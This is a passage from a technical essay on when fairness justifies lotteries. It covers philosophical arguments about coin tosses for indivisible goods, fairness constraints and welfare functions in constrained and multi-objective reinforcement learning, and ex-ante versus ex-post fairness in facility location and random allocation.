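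Fleurbaey supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose a device carries the name of the person who will get the kidney. If the name is Ann, using the device is the same as giving the kidney to Ann. If the name is Bob, an impartial planner should think using the device is equally good. Now suppose nobody can read the name. Since the planner would make the same judgment whichever name was there, Fleurbaey argues that she should make it without reading the name. A tossed coin is such a device, because the way it leaves the hand determines how it lands, but we can't read the result in advance. In his view, true physical randomness would make no practical difference.

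Diamond's supporters can reject the step from the readable name to the unreadable one. That step relies on the principle that if a policy is equally good however the facts turn out, it is equally good before anyone knows them. They deny this principle, which is the second requirement in the list above. They could say that the unreadable name is already a lottery, and that it is fair if neither patient was more likely to be named.

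Fleurbaey notices that it matters how Ann was chosen. Naming her looks bad if she is the niece of the king's butler, so he adds that an earlier coin toss selected her. Naming her is then plausibly as good as tossing a coin now. But this version of the example compares two lotteries held at different times, so it isn't much evidence against the view that there ought to be a lottery.

Fleurbaey still wants planners to care about how equal the results are. His rule replaces each possible result with its *equal-equivalent*, the benefit that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expectation. If the planner compares results by adding square roots, one person with 4 and another with 0 are as good as two people with 1 each, so naming Ann and tossing for the benefit are both worth 1. The shared toss is worth 2, since both people get 4 half the time. The expected sum of the roots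 was the same for all three, but Fleurbaey's rule ranks the shared toss higher because it follows people's own expectations whenever they are all certain to end up equally well off.

### Unfairness as part of the result

Another way to defend the coin toss is to describe the results more fully. If Bob loses a fair draw, he may be in a different position than if the planner never considered him, even though he goes without a kidney either way. Broome proposed in 1991 that the unfairness itself makes Bob worse off. Suppose it makes him 0.2 worse off. Then naming Ann has a total value of 0.8 and the coin toss still has 1, so a planner who adds up benefits prefers the coin toss. Her preference doesn't violate the independence axiom, because the coin toss no longer leads to the same results as naming someone.

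Fleurbaey considers a version in which good prospects are part of a good life, even if they come to nothing. Suppose the value of a life is the benefit someone finally gets plus half of what they expected at the start. With the benefit of 4, naming Ann gives her 6 and leaves Bob with 0. Tossing for it gives the winner 5 and the loser 1. The shared toss gives both 5 or both 1. The expected value for the worst-off person is then 0, 1 and 3, which is the intuitive ranking again, and it comes from a purely ex-post standard. (A planner who added everything up would still be indifferent, since the expected total is 6 in each case.)

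This proposal oddly implies that the planner should hold the draw as late as possible, so that people live with an equal chance for longer. Fleurbaey doesn't find that absurd. He also mentions a suggestion by Deschamps and Gevers that a coin toss would lose its value if the winner got the prize in the post without any explanation. On that view, the experience of having a chance is what counts. But someone who thinks the planner wrongs Bob by ignoring him will say that Bob is wronged whether or not he finds out.

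The main problem with fuller descriptions of results is that they can make the independence axiom too easy to satisfy. If any feature of the procedure can count as part of the result, almost any preference between lotteries can be made consistent with the axiom, so it rules out very little. Fleurbaey calls this a classical dilemma. To avoid it, Broome's supporters need an independent account of which differences are real harms. Unfairness is a reasonable candidate, but they would have to say how large the harm is, because an adding planner's decisions depend on that size.

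It may also matter whether society or the individuals themselves value the lottery. In the model Segal developed with Epstein, individuals care only about themselves and society values the lottery. Segal contrasts this with a model by Karni and Safra, in which each person has a sense of justice. If Ann and Bob both want a fair procedure for its own sake, a planner can favor the coin for that reason alone.

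### What a chance is worth

So far, we have treated a half chance of a kidney as worth half as much as a kidney. That follows if people maximize expected utility, but not everyone thinks a reasonable person must. The case for the coin depends on this assumption.

Suppose a half chance of the kidney is as good for each patient as a sure benefit of $c$, and the planner thinks that giving the whole benefit to one patient is as good as giving each of them $e$. If she judges a coin toss by how good it is for each patient beforehand, she considers it as good as giving each of them $c$. The toss is then better than simply naming Ann exactly when $c > e$, that is, when the planner dislikes inequality more than the patients dislike risk.

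If the planner only adds up benefits, $e$ is 0.5. With expected utility, $c$ is also 0.5, so there is a tie. But suppose the patients find risk bad in itself, and a chance $p$ is worth only $p^2$ to them. Then $c$ is 0.25, and the coin toss gives them a total of 0.5 instead of 1. A planner who adds up benefits should now avoid the lottery, because it harms both patients. To prefer it, she would have to think that one patient with 1 and one with 0 is worse than two patients with 0.25 each. That is a strong aversion to inequality, and it seems strange for the fairness of a coin toss to depend on it.

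The opposite assumption favors a coin toss. If a chance is itself a good, the first part of it may matter most, just as the first $1,000 matters more than the tenth. Suppose a chance $p$ is worth $\sqrt{p}$. A half chance is then worth about 0.71 to each patient, so the coin toss is worth about 1.41 in total, compared with 1 for giving one patient the kidney outright. Even a planner who only maximizes the total would prefer the toss. The assumption has some independent support, since it can explain why people dislike bets with unknown odds. But it also implies that a fair coin isn't always best. If a chance is worth $\sqrt{p}$ to Ann and $p$ to Bob, the largest total comes from giving Ann a chance of 1/4 and Bob 3/4. They would get different odds because of their attitudes to chances, even though they would benefit equally from the kidney. A planner who also cares about equality could stay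 closer to a fair coin.

Dillenberger and Segal (2024), in *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, find a related problem with equal chances in larger groups. Ten thousand children need places at ten schools that take a thousand each, and the obvious fair procedure gives every child a 1/10 chance at each school. Suppose that people dislike mixing, so that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is worse than either of them. Then any two children who both have a chance at the same three schools could trade some of those chances and both be better off. In an efficient allocation, nearly every child therefore has a chance at no more than two schools. Some children with identical preferences must face different lotteries, although the planner can make those lotteries equally attractive if all the children have the same preferences. Assigning these lotteries at random would restore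 identical chances, but it would also bring back the mixing that people dislike, at least if they care only about the overall odds. Dillenberger and Segal acknowledge that the evidence conflicts on whether people dislike mixing.

### Has nature already drawn lots?

Harsanyi also replied to Diamond that even if fairness did require a lottery, accidents of birth and later life already provide one. He asked why a bureaucrat's draw should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature."

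Suppose the army has to draft one of two people who differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule of always drafting the green-eyed person is a kind of lottery to someone who hasn't been born yet. Epstein and Segal largely concede this. Their axioms imply that *some* randomization is better than none, but not that it has to be artificial. Society should toss a coin if it is indifferent about which of the two to draft. But if it has an established rule and considers the matter settled by the chance that determined their eye color, it isn't indifferent, and a coin toss would make things worse.

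They then reverse the argument by imagining that doctors could exchange organs between people without cost or risk. When someone's kidneys failed, the government could do nothing, or it could force a randomly chosen person to swap kidneys with them. A planner who adds up utilities would be indifferent between these policies, as Harsanyi's theorem implies. Epstein and Segal can say that the forced swap is worse, because chance has already determined whose kidneys failed and people no longer have equal claims to healthy organs.

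This is a good reply to Harsanyi, but it gives the planner little guidance. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their model doesn't determine at what point people had equal claims, so she can't use it to decide whether a natural accident counts as a fair draw. People's judgments also vary with the stakes. Fleurbaey observes that nobody minds when researchers select survey samples by date of birth, but hardly anyone would accept valuable prizes being distributed this way unless the dates themselves were chosen by a draw.

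There is also a more technical reply. Harsanyi treats uncertainty about *who one will be* and uncertainty about *what will happen* as interchangeable. Mongin and Pivato point to a 2010 paper by Grant and colleagues, who argue that the two kinds of lottery needn't obey the same axioms. If they are right, a planner could prefer one kind to the other, and nature's lottery wouldn't automatically replace the coin.

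### Ties and unequal claims

Perhaps a lottery is only a way to break ties. The planner has to pick someone, she has no reason to pick Ann over Bob, and a coin is quick and hard to rig. This explains why people use coins, without assuming that coins make anything fairer. Broome himself ended a 1984 paper by saying that guarding against partiality might be the only merit of random selection.

We can test this by making the claims slightly unequal. If a lottery only breaks ties, it should disappear as soon as one patient would benefit a little more. By the quadratic welfare function with $k = 1/2$, it doesn't. Suppose the kidney is worth $a$ to Ann and 1 to Bob. The best chance to give Ann is

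| Benefit to Ann | 1 | 1.5 | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's chance under the quadratic function | 50% | 73% | 100% |
| Ann's chance if the planner adds up benefits | any | 100% | 100% |

So for a planner who values fair chances, a small advantage for Ann raises her odds but still leaves Bob a chance. If her advantage is large enough, the planner chooses her with certainty. How large it must be depends on $k$, whose value the axioms don't determine.

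Other ex-ante rules are less plausible here. A planner who wants the highest expected benefit for the worst-off person must equalize the two patients' expected benefits. If the kidney is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, Ann gets only a 1/3 chance, so the patient who would benefit more has worse odds. That may be reasonable when someone benefits less because they are badly off in other ways, but it's hard to accept as a general rule for kidneys.

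In a 1990 paper on fairness, Broome started from claims instead of benefits. He defined a claim as a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them, not just because it would be useful. Fairness, in his view, requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A kidney can't be divided this way, but the chance of receiving it can, and having a chance partly satisfies a claim. This explains why equal claims call for a fair coin. It also suggests a weighted lottery for unequal claims, with odds of two to one when one claim is twice as strong as the other. Broome treats fairness as only one consideration, so a planner may still give the kidney directly to Ann if a lottery would risk losing too much benefit.

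Someone has to decide how strong each person's claim is before a lottery can be weighted. Segal asks his audience to rank patients aged 60 years, 25 years and 5 days, and then to choose between parents and children, and between people who contribute more or less to society. A planner can avoid these comparisons by flipping a fair coin, which is one of its attractions, but she is still judging the patients' claims when she decides that the differences don't matter.

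## How do fairness requirements on a policy lead to randomization?

A planner who thinks that Ann and Bob should both have a chance can write this into a CMDP as a constraint. The reward functions so far added up everything that happened, no matter who it happened to. To keep people apart, the planner gives each person $i$ a separate reward $r_i$. If $V_i(\pi)$ is that person's expected total under policy $\pi$, the problem becomes

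$$\max_\pi \sum_i V_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge f_i \;\text{ for every person } i.$$

Requiring a minimum benefit for each person is the same as setting an upper limit on the negative of that benefit, so the problem is a CMDP with one constraint per person.

### A floor for each patient

Suppose a hospital has one free bed, which would bring a benefit of 10 to Ann or 6 to Bob, and the hospital requires each of them to have at least a 0.4 chance of getting it. (A chance is an expected total if we count 1 whenever the person gets the bed.) If Ann's chance is $p$, the expected benefit is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$, and the requirements allow any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The best choice is $p = 0.6$, which gives an expected benefit of 8.4, with 6 for Ann and 2.4 for Bob. No deterministic policy is feasible, because giving the bed to one patient with certainty leaves the other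 with no chance.

Only Bob's floor binds. Raising it by 0.01 would lower the expected total by 0.04, so its Lagrange multiplier is 4. If the hospital dropped the floor and added a bonus of 4 for choosing Bob, choosing either patient would be worth 10, which is the usual tie.

A floor on expected benefits can be too high for any policy to meet. If both patients must expect at least $f$, Ann needs a chance of at least $f/10$ and Bob a chance of at least $f/6$. The two chances can't add up to more than 1, so $f$ can be at most 3.75. To find the highest floor that everyone can have, a planner can add a variable $z$ to the linear program, require $V_i \ge z$ for everyone, and maximize $z$. Here this gives Ann a chance of 0.375 and Bob 0.625, so each expects 3.75 and the total is 7.5. As with the kidney, the patient who would benefit more gets the lower chance.

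The earlier counting argument also limits how much randomness this takes. Each of the $N$ floors allows one extra action, but $z$ takes the place of one of them, so maximizing the smallest expected total needs at most $N-1$ extra actions. For Ann and Bob, the limit is one extra action, which is the second name in the draw.

### One limit for everyone

A limit on the average over a population gives much weaker protection. Suppose a delivery company makes 30% of its deliveries in North and 70% in South. A Fast delivery makes one unit of noise and a Slow one makes none. A Fast delivery has a reward of 11 in North and 10 in South, and a Slow one has a reward of 4 in both. The expected noise per delivery may be at most 0.3.

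The best policy is to always choose Fast in North and Slow in South. It earns $0.3 \times 11 + 0.7 \times 4 = 6.1$ and uses the entire budget. It is deterministic, and North gets all the noise.

Now suppose each district has its own limit of 0.3 units per delivery there. The company did not need to randomize before, but now it earns more if it does. The only deterministic stationary policy that meets both limits is to choose Slow everywhere, which earns 4. Choosing Fast with probability 0.3 in each district also meets both limits and earns 5.89. Protecting North therefore reduces earnings by 0.21 with randomization and by 2.1 without it.

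### Welfare functions instead of floors

Someone has to choose the floors. A planner can instead maximize a welfare function of everyone's expected totals, as Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, proposed. They use the *generalized Gini* function, which comes from economists' work on income inequality. It sorts the expected totals from smallest to largest and gives smaller totals more weight:

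$$W = w_1 V_{(1)} + w_2 V_{(2)} + \dots + w_N V_{(N)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N > 0.$$

The weights add up to 1. If nearly all the weight is on $w_1$, the function depends almost entirely on the worst-off person, and if the weights are nearly equal, it is close to a plain average. A common alternative is *Nash welfare*, the product of the expected totals, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms.

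For the single bed, these rules give different odds:

| What the hospital maximizes | Ann's chance | Ann expects | Bob expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total benefit, with a 0.4 chance for each | 0.6 | 6 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Nash welfare | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
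| The smaller expected benefit | 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

Maximizing the Gini function either equalizes the expected benefits or gives Bob nothing. As long as Bob expects less than Ann, moving 0.01 of the chance from her to him lowers her expected benefit by 0.1 and raises his by 0.06. This improves welfare if $6w_1 > 10w_2$, which means $w_1 > 0.625$, and further transfers keep improving it until both expect the same. With a lower $w_1$, no transfer is worth making, so a welfare function can favor equality and still not call for a lottery.

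Maximizing Nash welfare gives each patient an equal chance at the bed, however much each would benefit from it. Doubling Bob's benefit adds the same constant to the logarithm of his expected total whatever the odds, so the best odds don't change.

Because these functions are concave, a mixture of policies can score higher than any deterministic policy. A plain or weighted sum of expected totals always reaches its maximum at some corner of the attainable set, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A concave function can instead reach its maximum partway along an edge or in the middle of a face. If it also increases with everyone's total, its maximum is on the boundary, so a mixture of at most $N$ deterministic policies can achieve it.

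A stationary policy can too, though it may have to randomize, as Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020. They also give an example, with weights of 5/9 and 4/9, in which the best policy depends on the starting state. If an agent follows the best policy from the first state, a different policy becomes best once it reaches the second. Budgets cause the same difficulty for backward induction. The difficulty disappears for long-run averages, roughly when the agent can get from any state to any other.

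### When does a mixture do strictly better?

If the welfare function is smooth and concave, solving one ordinary MDP shows whether randomizing can improve on the best deterministic policy. The reward in this MDP is a weighted sum of everyone's rewards. Each person's weight is the rate at which welfare rises with that person's expected total, measured at the best deterministic policy. If another policy has a higher weighted total, choosing it with a small probability raises welfare. If none does, the deterministic policy is the best of all policies, including randomized ones, because a concave function never rises above its tangent.

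*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one decision and two beneficiaries. The first action gives them 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3 and 1. Nash welfare ranks outcomes by the product of the two amounts, which is 4 for the first action and 3 for the second, so the first is the better deterministic choice. At that choice, each beneficiary's weight is the inverse of the amount they receive, $1/1$ and $1/4$. With these weights, the first action is worth 2 and the second 3.25, so shifting some probability to the second action raises welfare. The optimal policy chooses the first action with probability $7/12$, about 0.58, and gives the beneficiaries 1.83 and 2.75 on average, a product of about 5.04.

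At this optimum the weights are about 0.55 and 0.36, and both actions have a value of exactly 2. Fixing these weights in advance would therefore leave the two actions tied, just as the correct Lagrange multiplier does for a budget constraint. Kim and colleagues avoid the tie by adding a strictly convex penalty for deviating from the recorded data that their method learns from.

The general claim that randomizing improves fairness is sometimes made without enough care. In Proposition 8.3 of *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) state that for a concave welfare function, some randomized policy does at least as well as every deterministic one. This is trivially true because a deterministic policy counts as a randomized policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the best deterministic policy already satisfies the proposition.

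Their proof doesn't establish anything stronger. It draws a deterministic policy at random, writes $V$ for the resulting list of expected totals, and argues that

$$W(\mathbb{E}[V]) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[W(V)] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \text{ deterministic}} W(V(\pi)).$$

The first step is correct by Jensen's inequality. The second step, that an average is at least as large as the largest possible item, is false unless the draw only includes policies that tie for best.

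The bed example shows the gap in the proof. With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, giving Ann the bed scores 3.33 and giving it to Bob scores 2. A lottery that gives Ann a 0.375 chance beats both, with a score of 3.75. But the middle term of the proof is only $0.375 \times 3.33 + 0.625 \times 2 = 2.5$, so the second step fails. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, giving Ann the bed scores 4 and beats every lottery. Randomizing can therefore make a policy strictly fairer by these measures, but whether it does depends on the rewards and the weights, and concavity alone doesn't guarantee it.

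### Identical participants

If everyone is in the same position, the planner can maximize the average outcome and rely on a random draw for fairness. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for systems in which an operator directs many identical participants competing for limited resources, such as taxis competing for passengers. The operator maximizes its own expected reward plus a multiple of the participants' welfare.

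They start with any policy and shuffle the participants' roles at random. The operator's expected reward and the participants' average stay the same, but every participant now expects that average. Shuffling can't lower the welfare function, because the function is concave and doesn't depend on participants' names. They scale the function so that when everyone expects the same amount, it equals that amount. The fairest policy is therefore one that doesn't depend on who is who and maximizes the operator's reward plus the same multiple of the participants' average.

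A policy that ignores names can sometimes choose without randomizing, for example by sending the nearest taxi to a passenger. But if two taxis are waiting in the same place and only one passenger appears, the policy must give both the same chance, because a definite choice would have to use something other than their situation, such as their fleet numbers.

The theorem doesn't apply to Ann and Bob, who would benefit differently. Maximizing the average would give Ann the bed every time.

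Tu and colleagues tested the random assignment in a simulation of four taxi zones in Midtown Manhattan, using New York trip records and fleets of 10 to 60 taxis. Their trained agent decides how many taxis go to each zone. They assigned the trips either at random or always to the lowest-numbered taxis first. The drivers' average income was similar under both methods, but Gini welfare was clearly lower under the fixed order. With 60 taxis, random assignment and a separate price for each route, the average income was 45.9 and Gini welfare was 44.2, even though Gini welfare gave the lowest earner about half the weight. By the theorem, the two figures would be equal if they were computed from exact expected incomes, so the difference probably comes from chance in a limited number of simulated runs.

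A rule meant to make individual assignments fair can't make up for a bad overall plan. In a larger simulation with 15 zones and 60 taxis, Tu and colleagues compared their agent with a rule that gives trips to the lowest-earning drivers first. On a combination of the operator's reward and the drivers' Gini welfare, the agent scored about 421 and the rule about 260. But the rule used one fixed price while the agent could adjust prices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assignment rule.

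### Welfare of averages and average welfare

All these welfare functions take expected totals as input, so they measure fairness ex ante. Reinforcement learning researchers call this criterion the *scalarized expected return*, where scalarizing means turning several numbers into one. They call the ex-post criterion, which averages welfare across runs, the *expected scalarized return*. For a concave welfare function, the ex-post value is never higher than the ex-ante value, so Kim and colleagues call it a lower bound.

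Under the ex-post criterion, the hospital has no reason to hold a draw. As with the kidney, the smaller benefit is 0 in every run, so the product of the benefits is also 0. The Gini function is $w_2$ times the winner's benefit, so it is highest if Ann always wins.

This holds for long problems too, because the ex-post criterion turns them into ordinary MDPs. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, show how. Let $R$ be the list of what each person has received so far, and add it to the state. The reward for a step that gives people $r$ is the resulting rise in welfare,

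$$W(R + r) - W(R).$$

Over a run, these differences add up to the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare of the starting ones, because the intermediate terms cancel. Maximizing the expected sum therefore maximizes expected welfare. The problem now has one reward function and no budget, and with a fixed number of steps only finitely many lists $R$ can occur, so some deterministic policy is optimal. With discounting, the state must also include the current discount. Piunovskiy similarly added the accumulated cost to the state to handle limits that apply to every run.

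The deterministic policy has to depend on the past totals. Suppose Ann has received 10 and Bob 2, and the last step can give 1 to either of them. An agent maximizing any Gini function would give it to Bob. If Bob had 10 and Ann 2, the agent would give it to Ann, even though its options are the same.

For the ex-ante criterion, this kind of memory can't help, since a stationary policy already reaches the optimum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* claims an advantage for memory, but its example doesn't show one. In the example, one person has already received 10 and the other nothing, and the agent can add either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. With weights of 0.8 on the smaller amount and 0.2 on the larger, an agent that ignores the past prefers the equal split. An agent that counts the past prefers the first action, because the final totals then score 10 rather than 7. But every run reaches this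 point with the same totals, so a stationary policy can take the first action there too.

The two criteria are easy to confuse. Siddique and colleagues write that fairness requires the welfare of expected totals and that expected welfare can't ensure it, but their theorem is about expected welfare, and they treat the two as equivalent. For the bed, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, naming Ann scores 3.33 under their construction and the 0.375 lottery scores 2.5. Under the criterion they set out to maximize, the lottery scores 3.75. They later evaluate their agents by averaging the totals before computing welfare, so they test them on a different criterion from the one they train them on. The two criteria agree when everyone's totals are certain.

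The confusion also affects accounts of earlier work. In 2022, Fan and colleagues published a method for maximizing Nash welfare. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* describes the method's criterion as the welfare of expected totals, while *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, which has several of the same authors, describes it as expected welfare. Readers therefore need to check the formula to know whether a "fair" agent has a reason to randomize.

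### Tests with trained agents

Welfare functions can make results much more even while lowering the total only slightly. Kim and colleagues recorded 300 runs of an agent that moved at random through a small maze with three goals, each of which counted for a different beneficiary. They then trained new agents on these recordings alone. An agent trained for the largest total mostly went to the nearest goal. It earned 0.086 in total and scored 0.50 on Jain's index, a measure of evenness that is 1 if all three beneficiaries get the same and 1/3 if one gets everything. An agent trained for Nash welfare earned 0.082 in total, about 5% less, and scored 0.996.

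In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies*, Siddique and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of randomization itself. They trained one agent that chooses its actions deterministically and another that draws them at random, both with a memory of past totals. The tasks were to protect sea otters and the abalones they eat, gather three kinds of resources, and advertise seven products. The randomizing agent had the highest welfare scores in all three tasks, with five training runs per method.

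They also compared *hypervolume*, which is larger when an agent's set of policies covers more combinations of high totals. The randomizing agent's hypervolume was 2.91, compared with 2.34 without randomizing, in the species task and 24.4, compared with 20.4, in the gathering task (each in its own units). In the advertising task it was only slightly higher, at 10.62 compared with 10.51, with a reported margin of about 2.4. The randomizing agent also had a different learning rule, so the gains may not all come from randomizing. A cleaner test would compute the best policies with and without randomizing for the same small problem.

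A measure of evenness can improve while the worst-off still get almost nothing. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* takes an agent trained for the largest total and, without retraining it, raises the probability of actions that a second network estimates are better for welfare. In one task, the agent harvests four crops that grow back at different speeds. When the agent was trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the adjustment raised the total from 700 to 804 and lowered the coefficient of variation, a measure of unevenness, from 1.00 to 0.88. But earnings from the least-harvested crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03.

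A PPO agent trained from the start to maximize the Gini function earned 52 from that crop and 483 in total. Agents trained the same way with two other learning algorithms earned 0.00 and 0.05 from the worst crop. A fair objective therefore doesn't guarantee a fair agent. A floor on each person's expected total at least makes such failures easy to detect.

### A minimum chance of each treatment

In a clinical trial, a constraint can ensure that every patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. Suppose a standard treatment works half the time. A new one has an unknown success rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Two patients arrive one after the other, and the goal is to cure as many as possible. The state records which treatment the first patient got and whether it worked.

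Without a floor, the first patient should get the new treatment, which has an expected success rate of 1/2. If it works, its expected rate rises to 2/3 and the second patient should get it too. If it fails, the rate falls to 1/3 and the second patient should get the standard treatment. The expected number of cures is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{13}{12} \approx 1.083.$$

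Starting with the standard treatment gives only 1, because nobody learns anything about the new one.

Now suppose each patient must have at least a 0.1 chance of each treatment, whatever happened before. In terms of occupancy measures, this means

$$\rho(s,a) \ge 0.1 \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$$

for every state $s$ in which a patient arrives and every treatment $a$. These conditions are linear, so the problem is still a linear program. They also apply to each state separately, so backward induction works again. The doctor gives the treatment with the better prospects with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1. The expected number of cures falls to 1.06, and no deterministic policy is feasible.

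The floor could instead apply to each patient's chances before the trial begins. Then only the first patient's treatment needs to be drawn at random. The second patient's treatment can depend on the first patient's result, which alone gives the second patient a large enough chance of each treatment. The expected number of cures is 1.075. But if the new treatment fails for the first patient, the second has no chance of getting it, which the stricter floor rules out.

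The stricter floor may not be fairer to the second patient, because after a failure it gives her a 0.1 chance of a treatment that the doctor expects to be worse. The main argument for it is that others can learn from the results. If doctors assign treatments by chance, researchers can compare the treatments without wondering whether doctors gave one to healthier patients. Ann and Bob both want the bed, so a floor on each one's chance protects something that patient values, but that reason doesn't justify a floor on a treatment with worse prospects.

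### Using up a budget and sharing chances

The hospital bed and the choice between Fast and Slow have the same mathematical form. Both constrain an average that no single run can meet exactly. Just as some runs go over the budget for Fast, Bob gets nothing in 60% of runs and more than his floor in the rest.

The reasons for caring about the average are different. If the same company pays for all the runs, cheap ones make up for expensive ones. But Bob's case comes up only once, so beds he would have received in other runs are no use to him. His floor protects him only if a chance is worth having in itself, or if he has a right to one, as people who share Diamond's view of the coin toss believe.

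A limit that holds in every run also removes the need for one kind of draw but not the other. If the cost may never exceed 0.3 in any run, the agent chooses Slow and has no reason to randomize. The hospital already has such a limit, since it can never put two patients in one bed, but it still needs the draw to divide the chance of getting the bed among patients.

The two draws also can't always be replaced by the same substitutes. To use up a noise budget of 0.3, a company can choose Fast on any event with probability 0.3, and "the delivery is in North" works as well as a random number. But this is the worst event for sharing the noise fairly, because it always selects the same people. A substitute for the draw between Ann and Bob must not depend on any difference between them, unless that difference gives one of them a stronger claim.

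A separate limit for each district only partly solves this. If all households get the same number of deliveries, the company could meet North's limit of 0.3 by always choosing Fast for the same 30% of households there. This policy is deterministic, and those households get all of North's noise. To rule it out, the company needs a limit for each household. If each household gets only one delivery, the company must then draw at random to use Fast at all.

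## Can a policy give both fair chances and fair results?

Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to two identical goods, and a planner tosses a coin and gives both goods to the winner. Each has an equal chance and an expected share of one good, but one ends up with both goods and the other with none. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2022) use this example in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* to argue that a lottery should be fair both ex ante and ex post. If there were only one good, someone would have to go without, and a coin toss would at least share the chances. With two goods, the planner can avoid the unequal result by giving them one each.

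The toss is no better or worse than the alternative by an ex-ante standard, so the planner can satisfy both standards here. Whether she can do so in general depends on what she is dividing and what else she requires.

### How far apart the two standards can be

Ann and Bob live at opposite ends of a 10 km street, and the town is choosing a site for a library. Each person's result is their distance from the library, where shorter is better. The midpoint is 5 km from both, so it is the best site by either standard. But the town has to rely on where people say they live, and Bob could bring the library to his own door by claiming to live 10 km further out.

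Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study rules under which nobody can shorten their expected distance to the site by lying. They measure each rule by the largest expected distance any person faces (ex ante) and by the expected distance of whoever ends up farthest from the chosen site (ex post). They divide each figure by the distance the farthest person would face if the site were placed to make that distance as short as possible, which is 5 km here. They then take the worst ratio over all possible sets of homes.

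A coin toss between the two outermost homes gives everyone on the street an expected distance of exactly 5 km, so its ex-ante ratio is 1, the best possible. But the library is always 10 km from someone, so its ex-post ratio is 2, no better than letting Bob choose the site. Procaccia and Tennenholtz had already shown that the best possible ex-post ratio on a line is 1.5. Their rule chooses each of the outermost homes with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2, which makes the expected largest distance $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 5 = 7.5$ km. If Bob claims to live 1 km farther out, the midpoint moves half a kilometre closer to him, but the outer site moves 1 km past his home. The rule is twice as likely to choose the midpoint as that outer site, so his expected gain and loss cancel out.

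Nobody's expected distance is more than 5 km under this rule either. So on a line, a single rule achieves the best possible ratio by both standards, though the ratios differ.

| Where people live | Best possible ex-ante ratio | Best possible ex-post ratio |
|---|---|---|
| On a line | 1 | 1.5 |
| In a plane | between 1.09 and 1.598 | between 1.605 and 2 |
| In a space with very many dimensions | close to 2 | close to 2 |

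In the plane, Barak and Talgam-Cohen achieve a ratio of 1.598 by rotating the map by a random angle, drawing the smallest upright rectangle around the reported homes, and choosing one of its corners at random. They also prove that no truthful rule has an ex-post ratio below 1.605. The best ratios therefore differ by at least 0.007, and could differ by as much as 0.91.

Locations can have more than two dimensions if they represent opinions, with one dimension for each disputed issue. As the number of dimensions grows, both ratios approach 2, which the town could get without randomness by always choosing the same person's position. The proof gives a lower bound of about 1.31 for 100 dimensions and 1.92 for 10,000. All these ratios describe the worst case for rules that must give people no reason to lie about their locations. A planner who already knows where everyone lives can choose the center.

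### Turning chances into a lottery

Even a planner who knows what everyone wants may not be able to give everyone the same thing. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each get one of three goods, which they value as follows:

| | Piano | Bicycle | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Bob | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Carol | 11 | 6 | 10 |

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's goods more than their own. A lottery is envy-free ex ante if nobody values another person's *chances* more than their own.

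The planner could put the three people in a random order and let each pick their favorite of the remaining goods. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) uses an example with these preferences to show that this can cause envy ex ante. Ann gets the piano in three of the six possible orders, the bicycle in one and the desk in two, so her expected value is 9.17. Bob gets the bicycle in five orders and the desk in one, and Ann would value those chances at 9.33. She envies Bob because she competes with Carol for the piano, while he usually gets the bicycle, which Ann likes almost as much.

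A procedure called *probabilistic serial* removes the envy. It works as if the goods were food and everyone ate at the same speed, always from their favorite unfinished good. The share of a good that someone eats is their chance of getting it. Ann and Carol start on the piano and finish it after half a unit of time, while Bob eats half the bicycle. Ann then joins Bob at the bicycle, and Carol moves to the desk. When the bicycle is finished, Ann and Bob move to the desk too.

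| | Piano | Bicycle | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Carol | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Ann now expects 9.5 from her own chances, and would value Bob's at 9 and Carol's at 8.5. Nobody can envy anyone else, because at every moment each person is eating the good they like best among those left, and everyone eats at the same speed.

The planner still has to turn these chances into an actual allocation. If she drew a winner for each good separately, Ann could get all three. The planner can avoid this by drawing a whole allocation at once. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, a square table of chances whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of allocations that give each person exactly one good. The planner can use those weights as the probabilities of drawing each allocation.

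The weights are easy to find:

1. Choose an allocation that gives each person a good they have a positive chance of getting. One always exists, because any $k$ people have chances that add up to $k$, so they must have a chance at no fewer than $k$ different goods.
2. Give this allocation a weight equal to the smallest of the chances it uses, and subtract that weight from each of them.
3. Repeat until nothing is left. Each round reduces at least one chance to zero, so the process ends.

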